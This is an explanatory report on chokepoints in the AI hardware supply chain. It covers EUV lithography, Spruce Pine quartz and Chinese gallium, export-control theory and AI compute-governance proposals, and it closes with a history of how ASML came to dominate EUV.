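# Chokepoints in the AI hardware supply chain: EUV lithography, high-purity quartz and gallium

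## From quartz to AI server: where the three inputs are used

Large AI models run on specialised processors called accelerators, which companies install in data centres by the thousand. The supply chain for accelerators contains several chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off buyers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest parts of an advanced chip. Most of the quartz pure enough to hold molten silicon for chips comes from around Spruce Pine, a town in North Carolina. China produces nearly all of the world's newly extracted gallium, a metal used in some of the power electronics in AI servers, and in lasers and military radar. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept EUV machines out of China, and China has restricted gallium exports since 2023. A hurricane in 2024 drew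 wide attention to Spruce Pine.

Other steps in the supply chain are also highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the steps from minerals to models on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. EUV lithography scored 10,000 and gallium production 9,804, though the gallium figure counts China as a single supplier. Accelerator packaging, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does about 90 percent of the work, scored 8,100. The use of frontier AI models scored about 1,150, well under the 1,800 threshold that American competition authorities use for a highly concentrated market.

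### Growing the silicon

An AI accelerator starts as very pure silicon in a quartz crucible. According to MKS's *Silicon Wafer Production*, the wafer maker adds a measured amount of an element such as boron or phosphorus to set the silicon's electrical properties. The maker pumps the air out of the chamber to keep the hot silicon from oxidising, and heats the silicon past about 1,420 °C. Once it has all melted, a rod lowers a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly draws it upwards, and a large single crystal, the ingot, grows from the seed. The wafer maker Siltronic controls the temperature and flow of the melt, the rotation of the crystal and crucible, and the pulling speed. Saws then cut the ingot into wafers, the thin discs on which chipmakers build chips.

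Although the quartz does not end up in the chip, the crucible must be made from high-purity quartz rather than ordinary sand, because molten silicon touches its wall throughout the pull and impurities in the wall can pass into the crystal. High-purity quartz is natural quartz refined to a few tens of parts per million of impurities or less. The US Geological Survey's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) sets a slightly looser general limit of 100 parts per million and puts some ultra-high-purity products below 10. Chipmakers also need the material for parts of their processing equipment, but the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest identified the crucible as the real constraint.

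AI chips need silicon grown in a quartz crucible, and for now they mostly depend on Spruce Pine quartz. The float-zone method grows silicon without a crucible and yields the purest crystals, but it is hard to use for large ones. Kiel University's *Silicon Crystal Growth and Wafer Production*, an undated course text, describes float-zone crystals 150 millimetres across as already difficult and reports that nobody had made one of 300 millimetres, the diameter used for advanced chips. Synthetic quartz could replace natural quartz but seldom does because of its price, according to Goodin. The summary's estimates for 2025 are about $200 a kilogram for synthetic crystal as grown and at most $12 a kilogram for high-purity quartz, a difference of roughly seventeen times. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce some high-purity quartz, but in 2024 Semiconductor Digest judged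 that alternative supplies would cost much more to purify and would still fall short of Spruce Pine's grade.

### Printing the chip

The wafer goes to a chipmaker, which builds the processor on it layer by layer. For most layers a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the chipmaker then removes or adds material along the pattern. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The older method, deep ultraviolet lithography or DUV, in its most advanced form sends light of 193 nanometres through water and prints features down to 38 nanometres, by ASML figures that the market researcher TrendForce relayed in March 2025. An EUV machine, which makes its light from droplets of molten tin, works at 13.5 nanometres. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives the resolution of the standard model as 13 nanometres and says chipmakers use it for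 the complex foundation layers of "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm" chips. (Those labels name generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

EUV prints only a minority of the layers, even on the most advanced processors. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* reports that TSMC used EUV for up to four layers when it first brought the technology into volume production, and for up to fourteen in the 5 nm generation. ASML's chief executive at the time expected more than twenty at 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports only "a handful" at 3 nm, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast, but it also reports that DUV still does most of the patterning. ASML sold 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. A country that loses access to DUV machines therefore loses more of the chipmaking process than one that loses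 only EUV.

A chipmaker without EUV can use multi-patterning as a partial substitute, building one fine layer from several coarser DUV exposures or added processing steps. TSMC adopted EUV to do less multi-patterning. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and its *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML".

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it, and their reliance on EUV has differed. Samsung has printed memory with EUV since 2020. In March 2025 TrendForce reported that Samsung planned to use more than five EUV layers in its next memory process, and to use that process for HBM4, a recent generation of AI memory. Micron adopted EUV later. It built its HBM4 on a process called 1-beta (Micron,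 2025), and TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* identifies the later 1-gamma process as the company's first in production to use EUV. Together these sources imply, though neither states, that Micron shipped leading AI memory with no EUV layers.

That exception may not last. TrendForce (2026) reports that Micron expects 1-gamma to account for most of its memory output, and that SK hynix will use its own newest process for the successor to HBM4, due for mass production in 2027. EUV is already standard for leading-edge processors, and memory manufacturers, for whom it has been optional, are increasingly adopting it.

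### Gallium in the server

Packaging joins the finished processor and its memory into one unit, which goes onto a circuit board, into a server and then into a rack. The processor and memory are built on silicon, so gallium is not a base material for either. Gallium is used in the equipment around them, mainly in the power converters.

A data centre receives alternating current at thousands of volts, but its processors need direct current at about one volt. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual conversion steps. Transformers reduce the supply from, for example, 35,000 volts to 415. Power supply units in the rack convert this to direct current at 54 volts, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage further. These converters use transistors that switch on and off many thousands of times a second, losing some energy as heat each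 time. Gallium nitride transistors lose less energy than silicon ones at high switching speeds, and faster switching lets engineers use smaller coils and capacitors.

Gallium nitride converters save a modest amount of electricity. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (Intal and Ebong, 2026) gives an example with three conversion stages in a row, with efficiencies of 99.0, 98.5 and 98.4 percent. Multiplied together, these let about 95.96 percent of the power through. Raising the first stage to 99.3 percent, a level that good gallium nitride designs have reached, lifts the total to 96.25 percent. For computers that draw one megawatt, this saves 3.15 kilowatts directly and about 0.8 more in cooling. The total is close to 4 kilowatts, or 0.4 percent of the computers' draw, which is worth having, but a data centre could run without it. However, the example improves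 only one stage and leaves out the space that smaller converters free up in a crowded rack.

Engineers can also use silicon or silicon carbide, which contains no gallium. Intal and Ebong find silicon still highly competitive where switching speed and compactness matter less, and silicon carbide well established at high voltages. TrendForce's *Breaking Through the AI Power Wall* assigns silicon carbide to the high-voltage stages near the grid connection and gallium nitride to those nearer the server. Suppliers often combine the materials. The German chipmaker Infineon (2026) calls a mixture of silicon, silicon carbide and gallium nitride essential for AI data centres, though it sells all three. Its *12 kW high power density and high frequency PSU* describes a power supply that contains each of them. *SiC And GaN Suppliers Are The Next AI Rack Bottleneck*, by the investor blog Borecraft, relays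 a TrendForce projection that silicon carbide and gallium nitride together would reach 17 percent of data-centre power systems in 2026. The source is weak, but if the figure is even roughly right, plain silicon still accounts for most of these systems.

Substitution still takes time. Intal and Ebong warn that even a nominally equivalent gallium nitride transistor from another supplier may require changes to the circuit that drives it, the board layout and the cooling. Switching to a different material would presumably require at least as much. A manufacturer can avoid gallium far more easily in its next power supply than in one already in production.

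Demand for gallium may also grow, because NVIDIA wants to carry power to the rack as direct current at 800 volts and step it down to about 12 volts with a converter next to each processor. Gallium nitride is well suited to compact, fast-switching converters. *Navitas Skips 48 V Bus* (James, 2026) reports that at NVIDIA's GTC 2026 conference the American company Navitas showed a gallium nitride board that converts 800 volts to 6 in a single stage and switches a million times a second.

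But AI servers do not need the new 800-volt system yet. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), a rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation draws about 225 kilowatts, which conventional power supplies can still deliver. The next generation, due in the second half of 2027, should draw about 660 kilowatts, and TrendForce expects wide use of 800 volts in 2028. In *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* (2026), NVIDIA also promises a version that works with the alternating-current wiring in existing buildings. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could equal up to 10 percent of present supply.

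Another compound, gallium arsenide, is used in the lasers and light detectors of some optical links, the fibre connections that carry data between machines. The dependence on gallium is partial here too. *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's summary for the metal (Schnebele, 2026), lists indium phosphide as a substitute in infrared lasers of certain wavelengths, and NVIDIA links the accelerators inside a rack with copper rather than fibre.

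Military users have fewer alternatives to gallium. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium arsenide and gallium nitride in many defence applications. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, cite an estimate of 77 kilograms of gallium for a single battery of THAAD, an American missile defence system. On this evidence, a gallium shortage would hurt radar makers sooner than AI server makers.

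The United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. Akimitsu explains why such a small import bill can still carry a large risk. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a power supply, tripling its price would add about 0.2 percent, which a manufacturer could easily absorb. But if the gallium never arrived, the manufacturer would need a stockpile or a design that used another material.

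### Who supplies what, and how governments can stop it

| Input | Main suppliers | Country | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100 percent |
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | United States (Spruce Pine) | About 95 percent of the ultra-high-purity grade (2024) |
| Primary gallium | Chinese refiners | China | 99 percent (2025) |

The quartz figure comes from Semiconductor Digest and the gallium figure from Schnebele. Primary gallium is metal newly extracted from ore, mostly as a by-product of processing bauxite for aluminium, and excludes gallium recycled from factory scrap. The table does not show every border that the goods cross. Goodin notes that at least one of the Spruce Pine companies sends its quartz overseas for further processing.

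Governments control such trade mainly through export licences, which sellers need to sell controlled items abroad. Each licence covers a single sale or a class of sales. The United States, the European Union and China each keep a list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and a listed item generally needs a licence for some or all destinations. Gallium is dual-use because it is used in both radar and server power supplies.

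A licence requirement does not stop trade by itself. When China introduced one for gallium in 2023, exporters had to disclose who would use the metal and for what, and Powers-Riggs and colleagues report that the authorities at first approved most applications. In December 2024, China adopted a much stricter rule for American buyers, a presumption of denial, under which sellers may still apply but officials will refuse unless they see a special reason to agree. Schnebele calls the measure a ban, and buyers would have noticed little difference. Unlike a ban in the strict sense, though, it lets the government approve a single shipment without changing the rule.

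Officials can also turn an ordinary licence requirement into an effective ban by not granting licences. China suspended its presumption of denial in November 2025. But AXT, a maker of gallium arsenide wafers with plants in China, said in its results for the last quarter of that year that it had still received no permit to export them to the United States.

All these rules cover goods leaving a country's own territory, but the American Foreign Direct Product Rule also extends US export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. A company in Europe or Asia may therefore need the US government's permission to sell its own product to a third country. The rule matters most for chips and chipmaking machines because American technology is so common in both.

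A threat leaves the rules unchanged, so the supplier keeps shipping while the buyer has to decide whether to give way, look for another source or stockpile. Trade figures are a poor guide to whether a threat is working, because a frightened buyer may import more than before.

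## When a dominant supplier gives a state power over others

A company that dominates its market can charge high prices, but its dominance alone doesn't give its government power over other countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain what else the government needs, and much of the later work on chokepoints builds on their account.

### Hubs and the governments that control them

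Farrell and Newman argue that firms looking for efficiency tend to send their money, data or goods through a few central hubs, and that each new user makes a hub more attractive to the next. Hubs can therefore form without a government planning them. Once everyone depends on a hub, individual users find it hard to leave, and the state with authority over it gains two kinds of power. It can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch every inmate from the centre.

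Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The United States and its European allies, acting together, could make SWIFT hand over data and cut countries off. On the internet, by contrast, American officials could obtain data from the companies that ran the main hubs, but had no domestic institutions for shutting another country out. A state therefore needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and the laws and agencies to use it. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to cooperate.

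The Dutch government has legal authority over ASML and can exercise it through a licensing system. The United States has a weaker claim, based on the American technology in ASML's machines. China has full authority over its gallium refiners. Applications for its export licences name the final user and the purpose, so officials also learn which foreign firms depend on the metal, a small-scale version of the panopticon effect. The Spruce Pine quartz mines are on American soil, so the United States can control their exports under its own law.

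*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML to illustrate the choice between coercing a firm and coercing its government. To keep lithography machines out of China, the United States can threaten ASML itself or press the Dutch government to impose controls. In the paper's model, threatening many small firms has an advantage because each considers only its own losses and ignores how giving in weakens the others, whereas a government takes those effects into account. The advantage of pressing a government is that the stronger country can threaten it with losses in one industry to obtain a change in another, where it may have little leverage over the firms. ASML is a single large company, so the advantage of threatening firms hardly applies, and the model seems to favour pressing the Dutch government.

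Gallium fits the theory less well. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Gallium needs no such infrastructure, but it has almost no suppliers outside China. An older theory, about dependence between trading partners, fits it better. The economist Albert Hirschman set it out in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), prompted by Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the war. He argued that trade can benefit both sides and still leave one much more dependent, which gives the other political power. The concentration index that Akimitsu applied to the AI supply chain comes from the same book. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger write in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025) that economists then largely neglected the subject, while political scientists took it up from the 1970s. One of them,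 David Baldwin, wrote *Economic Statecraft* (1985), which provides a framework for judging economic pressure.

### What a cut-off costs

Economists who have returned to the subject reason that a country will accept a demand only if doing so would harm it less than losing the supply. It would not make a concession that cost it $2 billion to avoid a cut-off that would cost it $1 billion. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) therefore measure a state's power by the loss it could impose, and they derive a formula for the most important part of that loss.

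The formula uses two numbers. The first, w, is the share of the buyer's spending on an input that goes to the suppliers who will stop selling. The second is the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, the quantity bought from it falls by about s percent relative to the quantity bought from the other. The formula applies when s is above 1.

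Under the standard assumption that s is constant, the buyer's cost index (the least it must spend to obtain one unit's worth of the input) depends on a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. Removing suppliers with a combined share w leaves 1 − w of the sum. The index equals the sum raised to the power −1/(s − 1), so the cut-off multiplies it by

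(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1)).

| Share of supply lost (w) | Cost multiplied by, if s = 5 | Cost multiplied by, if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.78 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 3.16 | 100 |

Costs rise steeply near monopoly because they depend on how much supply is left without the dominant supplier. When that supplier's share goes from 90 to 99 percent, the remaining supply falls to a tenth of what it was. Each such cut multiplies the cost by the same factor, 1.78 when s is 5 and 10 when s is 2. At 100 percent, ASML's share of EUV machines, the formula gives an infinite cost, meaning that the buyer cannot obtain the input.

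The buyer's total loss can still be finite, because in the full model it can also turn to domestic suppliers or use less of the input. Clayton and colleagues (2025) use ASML as an example, arguing that withholding its machines from China gives power only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes. Multi-patterning with DUV machines is one imperfect substitute.

By the same arithmetic, a buyer needs only a little new supply to become much safer. With s at 5, reducing the dominant supplier's share from 99 to 90 percent lowers the cost factor from 3.16 to 1.78. A further reduction to 50 percent, more than four times as large in percentage points, lowers it only to 1.19. Clayton and colleagues apply this to finance, where the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the services a country buys from abroad. With their elasticity of about 1.8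 for financial services, a fall in that share from 90 to 80 percent would cut the factor from about 19 to 8. The new supplier would gain far less power over the buyer, since withdrawing its 10 percent would raise costs by only about 14 percent.

The results in the table depend heavily on s, which economists find hard to estimate. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods, so the middle column is closer to ordinary trade and the right-hand column to finance. Their values for goods and finance are both averages over very broad categories. A low value is probably more realistic for something as specialised as an EUV machine or the gallium in a radar. Clayton and colleagues also find that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing, but they note that the broad categories behind this finding can hide China's control of particular minerals used in chipmaking.

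Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, derive a similar measure from a model of trade disputes. A country's expected leverage rises with its share of the target's imports, and that share matters more for goods where trade responds little to price. The target can also threaten retaliation in their model, so power depends on the difference between the two sides' leverage. A Dutch ban on EUV machines or a Chinese ban on gallium therefore looks less powerful if the target can withhold something in return.

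### What the formula leaves out

Clayton and colleagues intend their measure for the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases among existing suppliers. It leaves out the first months of a cut-off, when a buyer can use its stocks. The United States spends so little on imports of gallium metal that the government could easily buy a year's supply, although some gallium also arrives inside wafers. China had no stock of EUV machines to use because it never received one.

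The measure also leaves out how long it takes to build new supply, which the paper lists as a subject for future research. That time differs greatly between the inputs. Because gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, Akimitsu attributes China's dominance to its processing plants rather than its geology. Other countries with alumina refineries could add gallium recovery, at a cost. Replacing ASML would mean reproducing a whole industry of specialised suppliers.

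Smuggling weakens control most where control is nearly complete. Suppose a state controls 99 percent of an input and bans its sale, but a tenth of the banned goods still gets through. The buyer then loses about 89 percent of its supply, and with s at 5 its costs rise by a factor of 1.74 instead of 3.16. The actual increase would be larger than 1.74, because this calculation assumes smugglers charge the old price and they would charge more. Gallium is also easier to smuggle than a lithography machine, because a few kilograms are much easier to hide.

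The formula's most serious omission for gallium is physical shortage. It assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell as much as the buyer wants at the old price. That may be close enough to true for a small country buying on a large world market. But if China stopped selling gallium to everyone, the suppliers of the remaining 1 percent could not meet the rest of the world's demand at any price.

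Gallium's tiny share of costs makes the formula still more misleading. Tripling the price of gallium would hardly change the cost of power supplies, so by the formula China would have almost no power over the companies that make them. But a factory without gallium cannot make gallium nitride transistors, so it loses the value of the transistors, not just that of the metal. This is why estimates of what a gallium ban would cost the United States far exceed the value of its gallium imports.

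Evidence from natural disasters supports this reasoning. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly where the input was specific and hard to replace. However, a government that threatens a ban gives buyers time to prepare, whereas disasters come without warning.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) builds a model closer to a sudden shortage. Prices stay fixed, and suppliers ration what they have. Inputs are complements, so a factory short of coal cannot use more steel instead. The paper simulates cutting all trade between each pair of 80 economies, 3,160 pairs in total, and defines the more powerful side as the one that loses the smaller share of its economic activity. In the median pair, one side loses more than four times as much as the other. The United States is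 the more powerful side against all 79 partners, including China.

Much of that result reflects the size of the American economy, since the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The result also applies to a complete break in trade, and a country that would fare better in one can still be vulnerable to losing its supply of a single metal. Bhattathiripad and Veetil divide each economy into fifty industries, far too few to show gallium separately.

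### How leverage wears out

A state that uses its leverage gives the target a reason to escape it. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure that international trade relied on, including submarine telegraph cables, and made plans to use it against its enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. Farrell and Newman take this example from the historian Heidi Tworek.

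In the theory of Clayton and colleagues, governments that expect coercion subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict the use of the foreign input before anyone threatens them. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all end up worse off than they would have been without coercion or the defences against it. The dominant state can do better by binding itself to limited demands, because others then stay in its network. But they have to believe its promise of restraint, and each new export ban makes the next promise harder to believe. A target can also remove much of the leverage by replacing only part of the supply, because the harm from a cutoff rises steeply as the supplier nears monopoly.

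American controls on AI chips have produced arguments for and against such measures, several of which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warned in 2024 that Chinese firms were removing American parts from their products or designing around the controls, which would make the controls less effective over time. A Brookings commentary of January 2025 argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Export restrictions were also expected to cost the American chip designer Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. But another CSIS study examined thirty firms and found no harm to innovation.

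Supporters of controls can reply that delay is worthwhile even if the target eventually replaces the supplier. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Baldwin's framework, in which a government should compare economic pressure with what would have happened otherwise and judge it by its cost-effectiveness, because full compliance almost never occurs. Suppose a country could import a machine today but would need ten years to build its own, even with a crash programme. A ban that provokes such a programme still delays the country's access to the machine by ten years.

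The strength of this reply depends on what the target would have done without the ban. The ban gave up little future leverage if the target was already determined to build its own machine, but it exchanged a lasting dependence for a temporary advantage if the target would have gone on importing for decades. China has a programme to develop its own lithography machines, but that does not show how much of the programme the export controls caused.

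In Gurney and colleagues' model, the target's government mobilises once it detects the pressure, so the sender gains most while its influence remains unnoticed. Export controls give the sender little time before detection, since exporters have to know the rules to obey them.

### Slowing a rival, winning a concession, enforcing an agreement

Governments use chokepoints for different purposes, and a tactic that serves one purpose can hinder another. To slow a rival, a government has to cut off the supply for as long as possible. The rival doesn't have to agree to anything, and the policy can succeed for years until a substitute becomes available. The controls on EUV machines mostly fit this description.

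A government that wants a concession is better off if it never has to carry out its threat. It must also convince the target that supplies will continue, or resume, once the target gives way. If the target expects a permanent ban whatever it does, it has no reason to concede and a strong incentive to find another supplier. China tightened its gallium rules in 2024 and partly suspended them a year later, so they look more like a bargaining tool than a permanent ban.

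Some researchers who fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI want to use the same supply chain to enforce an agreement to stop or limit its development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists restrictions on equipment such as EUV machines and materials such as silicon wafers among the measures that could support a halt. It rates these restrictions as technically possible but requiring significant effort.

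One plan from Barnett and colleagues, a Chip Production Moratorium, would pause the manufacture of new AI chips worldwide. Only a few dozen highly advanced factories make such chips, and the factories are expensive, large and fragile. Rival states could check from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had shut down, which is much easier than finding out what computation is running inside a data centre. Barnett and colleagues also consider a moratorium that one side imposes unilaterally, as a last resort.

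*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader "Compute Pause Button". It would combine export controls on chipmaking tools, limits on production, and a system for tracking key materials, equipment and finished chips. Hardware in the chips would also block training runs above an agreed amount of computation. The paper acknowledges that regulators would have to keep revising this limit, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

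Hardware controls of this kind may arrive late. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed twenty mechanisms and found that those most necessary for verifying a treaty, such as meters built into chips, were also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment, a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated over roughly the same period, which would reduce the chance to govern AI through a handful of suppliers. Efforts to slow a rival may speed this up. If China built its own EUV machines, the Dutch government could no longer use its control of ASML to hold China to an agreement.

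Restrictions on EUV machines and materials don't affect chips already in data centres, which is their main weakness. Barnett and colleagues accept that their moratorium's effect depends on how soon governments adopt it. They cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace, a two-year delay would leave ten times as much computing power beyond the moratorium's reach. They still think a production halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research into better algorithms. That seems optimistic, because developers could keep improving their algorithms and running them on the chips they already had.

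## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines, 1997 to 2018

Researchers in Japan and the United States showed in the 1980s that EUV lithography could work, and American national laboratories did much of the early engineering in the 1990s. After more than a decade of delays, and with money from its own customers, ASML shipped its first EUV machine for volume production in 2018, by which time its Japanese rivals had given up.

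### How the machine works

An EUV machine makes its light by shooting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, each around 25 micrometres across, and hitting every droplet twice with a laser. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. The second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, and the plasma emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. In the first volume-production machines, a laser of more than 20 kilowatts yielded only about 250 watts of usable EUV light.

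Air absorbs light of this wavelength, so the light has to travel through a near-vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, which rules out the lenses used in DUV machines. ASML uses mirrors instead, but a single polished surface would reflect almost none of the light. The German optics company Zeiss therefore coats each mirror with 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about 7 nanometres thick, or half the wavelength. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the spacing keeps these reflections in step, so they reinforce one another and together return about 70 percent of the light.

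A curved mirror gathers the light from the plasma and sends it to other mirrors, which shape the beam and aim it at the mask. The mask holds the pattern for one layer of the chip. Unlike the transparent plate used in a DUV machine, an EUV mask is a mirror with absorbing material wherever the pattern should stay dark. Six more mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer.

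The wafer lies on a moving stage. The light covers only a narrow strip at a time, so the mask and the wafer slide in step, the mask four times as fast, until the light has swept over the whole pattern. The stage then moves the wafer to the next area to be exposed. Each layer has to line up with the ones below it to within a nanometre or two. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, even a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter at this precision.

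Between the light source and the wafer, the light bounces off about ten mirrors, counting the mask. If each returns 70 percent, the share that gets through is

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 percent. Of 250 watts leaving the source, roughly 7 would reach the wafer, and other losses reduce that further. The light-sensitive coating needs a certain dose for each exposure, so weak light means slow printing. Small improvements to the mirrors are therefore worth a great deal. At 72 percent instead of 70, ten mirrors would deliver a third more light.

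### How fine a pattern it can print

ASML's *Strategic report*, from the same annual report, explains resolution with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers the other things engineers can improve, such as the angles at which light strikes the mask. For a single exposure of closely spaced lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25. The table gives the k1 implied by the resolution ASML publishes for each type of machine.

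| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature | Implied k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 0.33 |

Immersion DUV cannot print features much smaller than it already does. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, and the water between lens and wafer raises it to 1.35. Even a perfect process, with k1 at 0.25, would only reduce the smallest features from 38 nanometres to 36.

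EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but the features it prints are only about three times smaller. This is mostly because EUV mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light than a DUV lens. High-NA machines, the newest kind, partly make up for this with larger mirrors. Hetzner (2021), in *‘Gone too far’*, describes mirrors a metre across, polished precisely enough to place an image to within 20 picometres, less than the width of an atom.

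The larger mirrors also have a drawback for AI chips. A High-NA machine shrinks the pattern by a factor of eight instead of four in one direction, so each exposure covers half the standard area. The largest AI processors fill nearly all of the standard area. To use High-NA for them, a chipmaker would have to print a layer in two halves that join exactly, or divide the processor into smaller chips.

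### From American laboratories to a Dutch company

In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, used multilayer mirrors to print patterns with similar light. Bell Labs in the United States soon began related work. Three American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, then took up the problem. They already had experience with lasers, plasmas and X-ray optics from nuclear weapons and fusion research.

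Federal funding for the project ended in the mid-1990s, so in 1997 Intel formed a consortium called EUV LLC with two other American chipmakers, AMD and Motorola. The consortium agreed to pay the laboratories about $250 million over several years to develop the technology and build a prototype. But chipmakers do not make lithography machines, so another company would have to turn the prototype into a product.

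The obvious candidates were Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led the world market. They had overtaken their American competitors in the 1980s, so many politicians in Washington did not want them to benefit from research that American taxpayers had paid for. The US government kept Nikon out of the consortium's work. ASML, founded in 1984 as an offshoot of the Dutch electronics company Philips, was smaller and looked less threatening. The Department of Energy let ASML join in 1999, after it promised to do research and buy parts in the United States.

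Silicon Valley Group, the only sizeable American maker of advanced lithography machines left, also had access to the consortium's results. ASML agreed in October 2000 to buy it for about $1.6 billion in shares. The US government reviewed the sale on security grounds because a subsidiary, Tinsley, had made precision optics for the American military, and approved it in 2001 after ASML agreed to try to sell Tinsley. The purchase left ASML as the only lithography company with a direct claim on the laboratories' findings. ASML had also been developing EUV in Europe since 1998, in a publicly funded programme with Zeiss and the British company Oxford Instruments.

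Washington's exclusion of Nikon from American EUV research only partly explains why ASML won. The exclusion delayed Nikon and lost it Intel's backing, but Nikon still delivered a full-size EUV prototype to a Japanese research consortium around 2008. It stopped before selling a production machine because it lacked the willingness, or the money, to keep going through the decade that followed.

ASML also struggled that decade. Hetzner reports that the company had hoped to deliver its first machines to Intel in 2005, and that its own staff later called the long delay the "Dark Ages of EUV". In 2006 it shipped two demonstration machines to research centres, imec in Belgium and one in Albany, New York. Chipmakers began to receive pre-production models in 2010, but the light source produced around 10 watts when the industry wanted 250, so a machine that should have printed more than a hundred wafers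 an hour printed only a handful. Chipmakers kept using immersion DUV and multi-patterning.

### Customers pay for the last stage

By 2012 the largest chipmakers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, needed EUV so badly that they bought shares in ASML and separately helped fund its research over five years.

| Investor | Stake in ASML | Paid for the shares | Paid towards research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15 percent | €2.5 billion | €829 million |
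| TSMC | 5 percent | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3 percent | €503 million | €276 million |

Some of the research money went not to EUV but to machines for 450-millimetre wafers, a larger size that the industry later abandoned. The investors received no ordinary voting rights, and ASML remained free to sell the machines to any chipmaker. The deal was still discouraging for potential competitors, because the three companies most likely to buy a rival's EUV machine had just paid ASML nearly €1.4 billion to help develop its next machines.

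ASML also bought Cymer, the San Diego company that made the light source and was responsible for the worst of the delay. It announced the purchase, for about €1.95 billion, in October 2012 and completed it in May 2013. Over the next four years, ASML and its new division raised the light source's power from tens of watts to the 250 watts chipmakers had been waiting for, enough to process about 125 wafers an hour.

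Zeiss, long ASML's main supplier of optics, was not for sale. In November 2016 ASML instead paid €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and promised some €760 million more over six years for research and equipment, mainly for High-NA. The stake is just below the level at which German company law normally lets a shareholder block major decisions.

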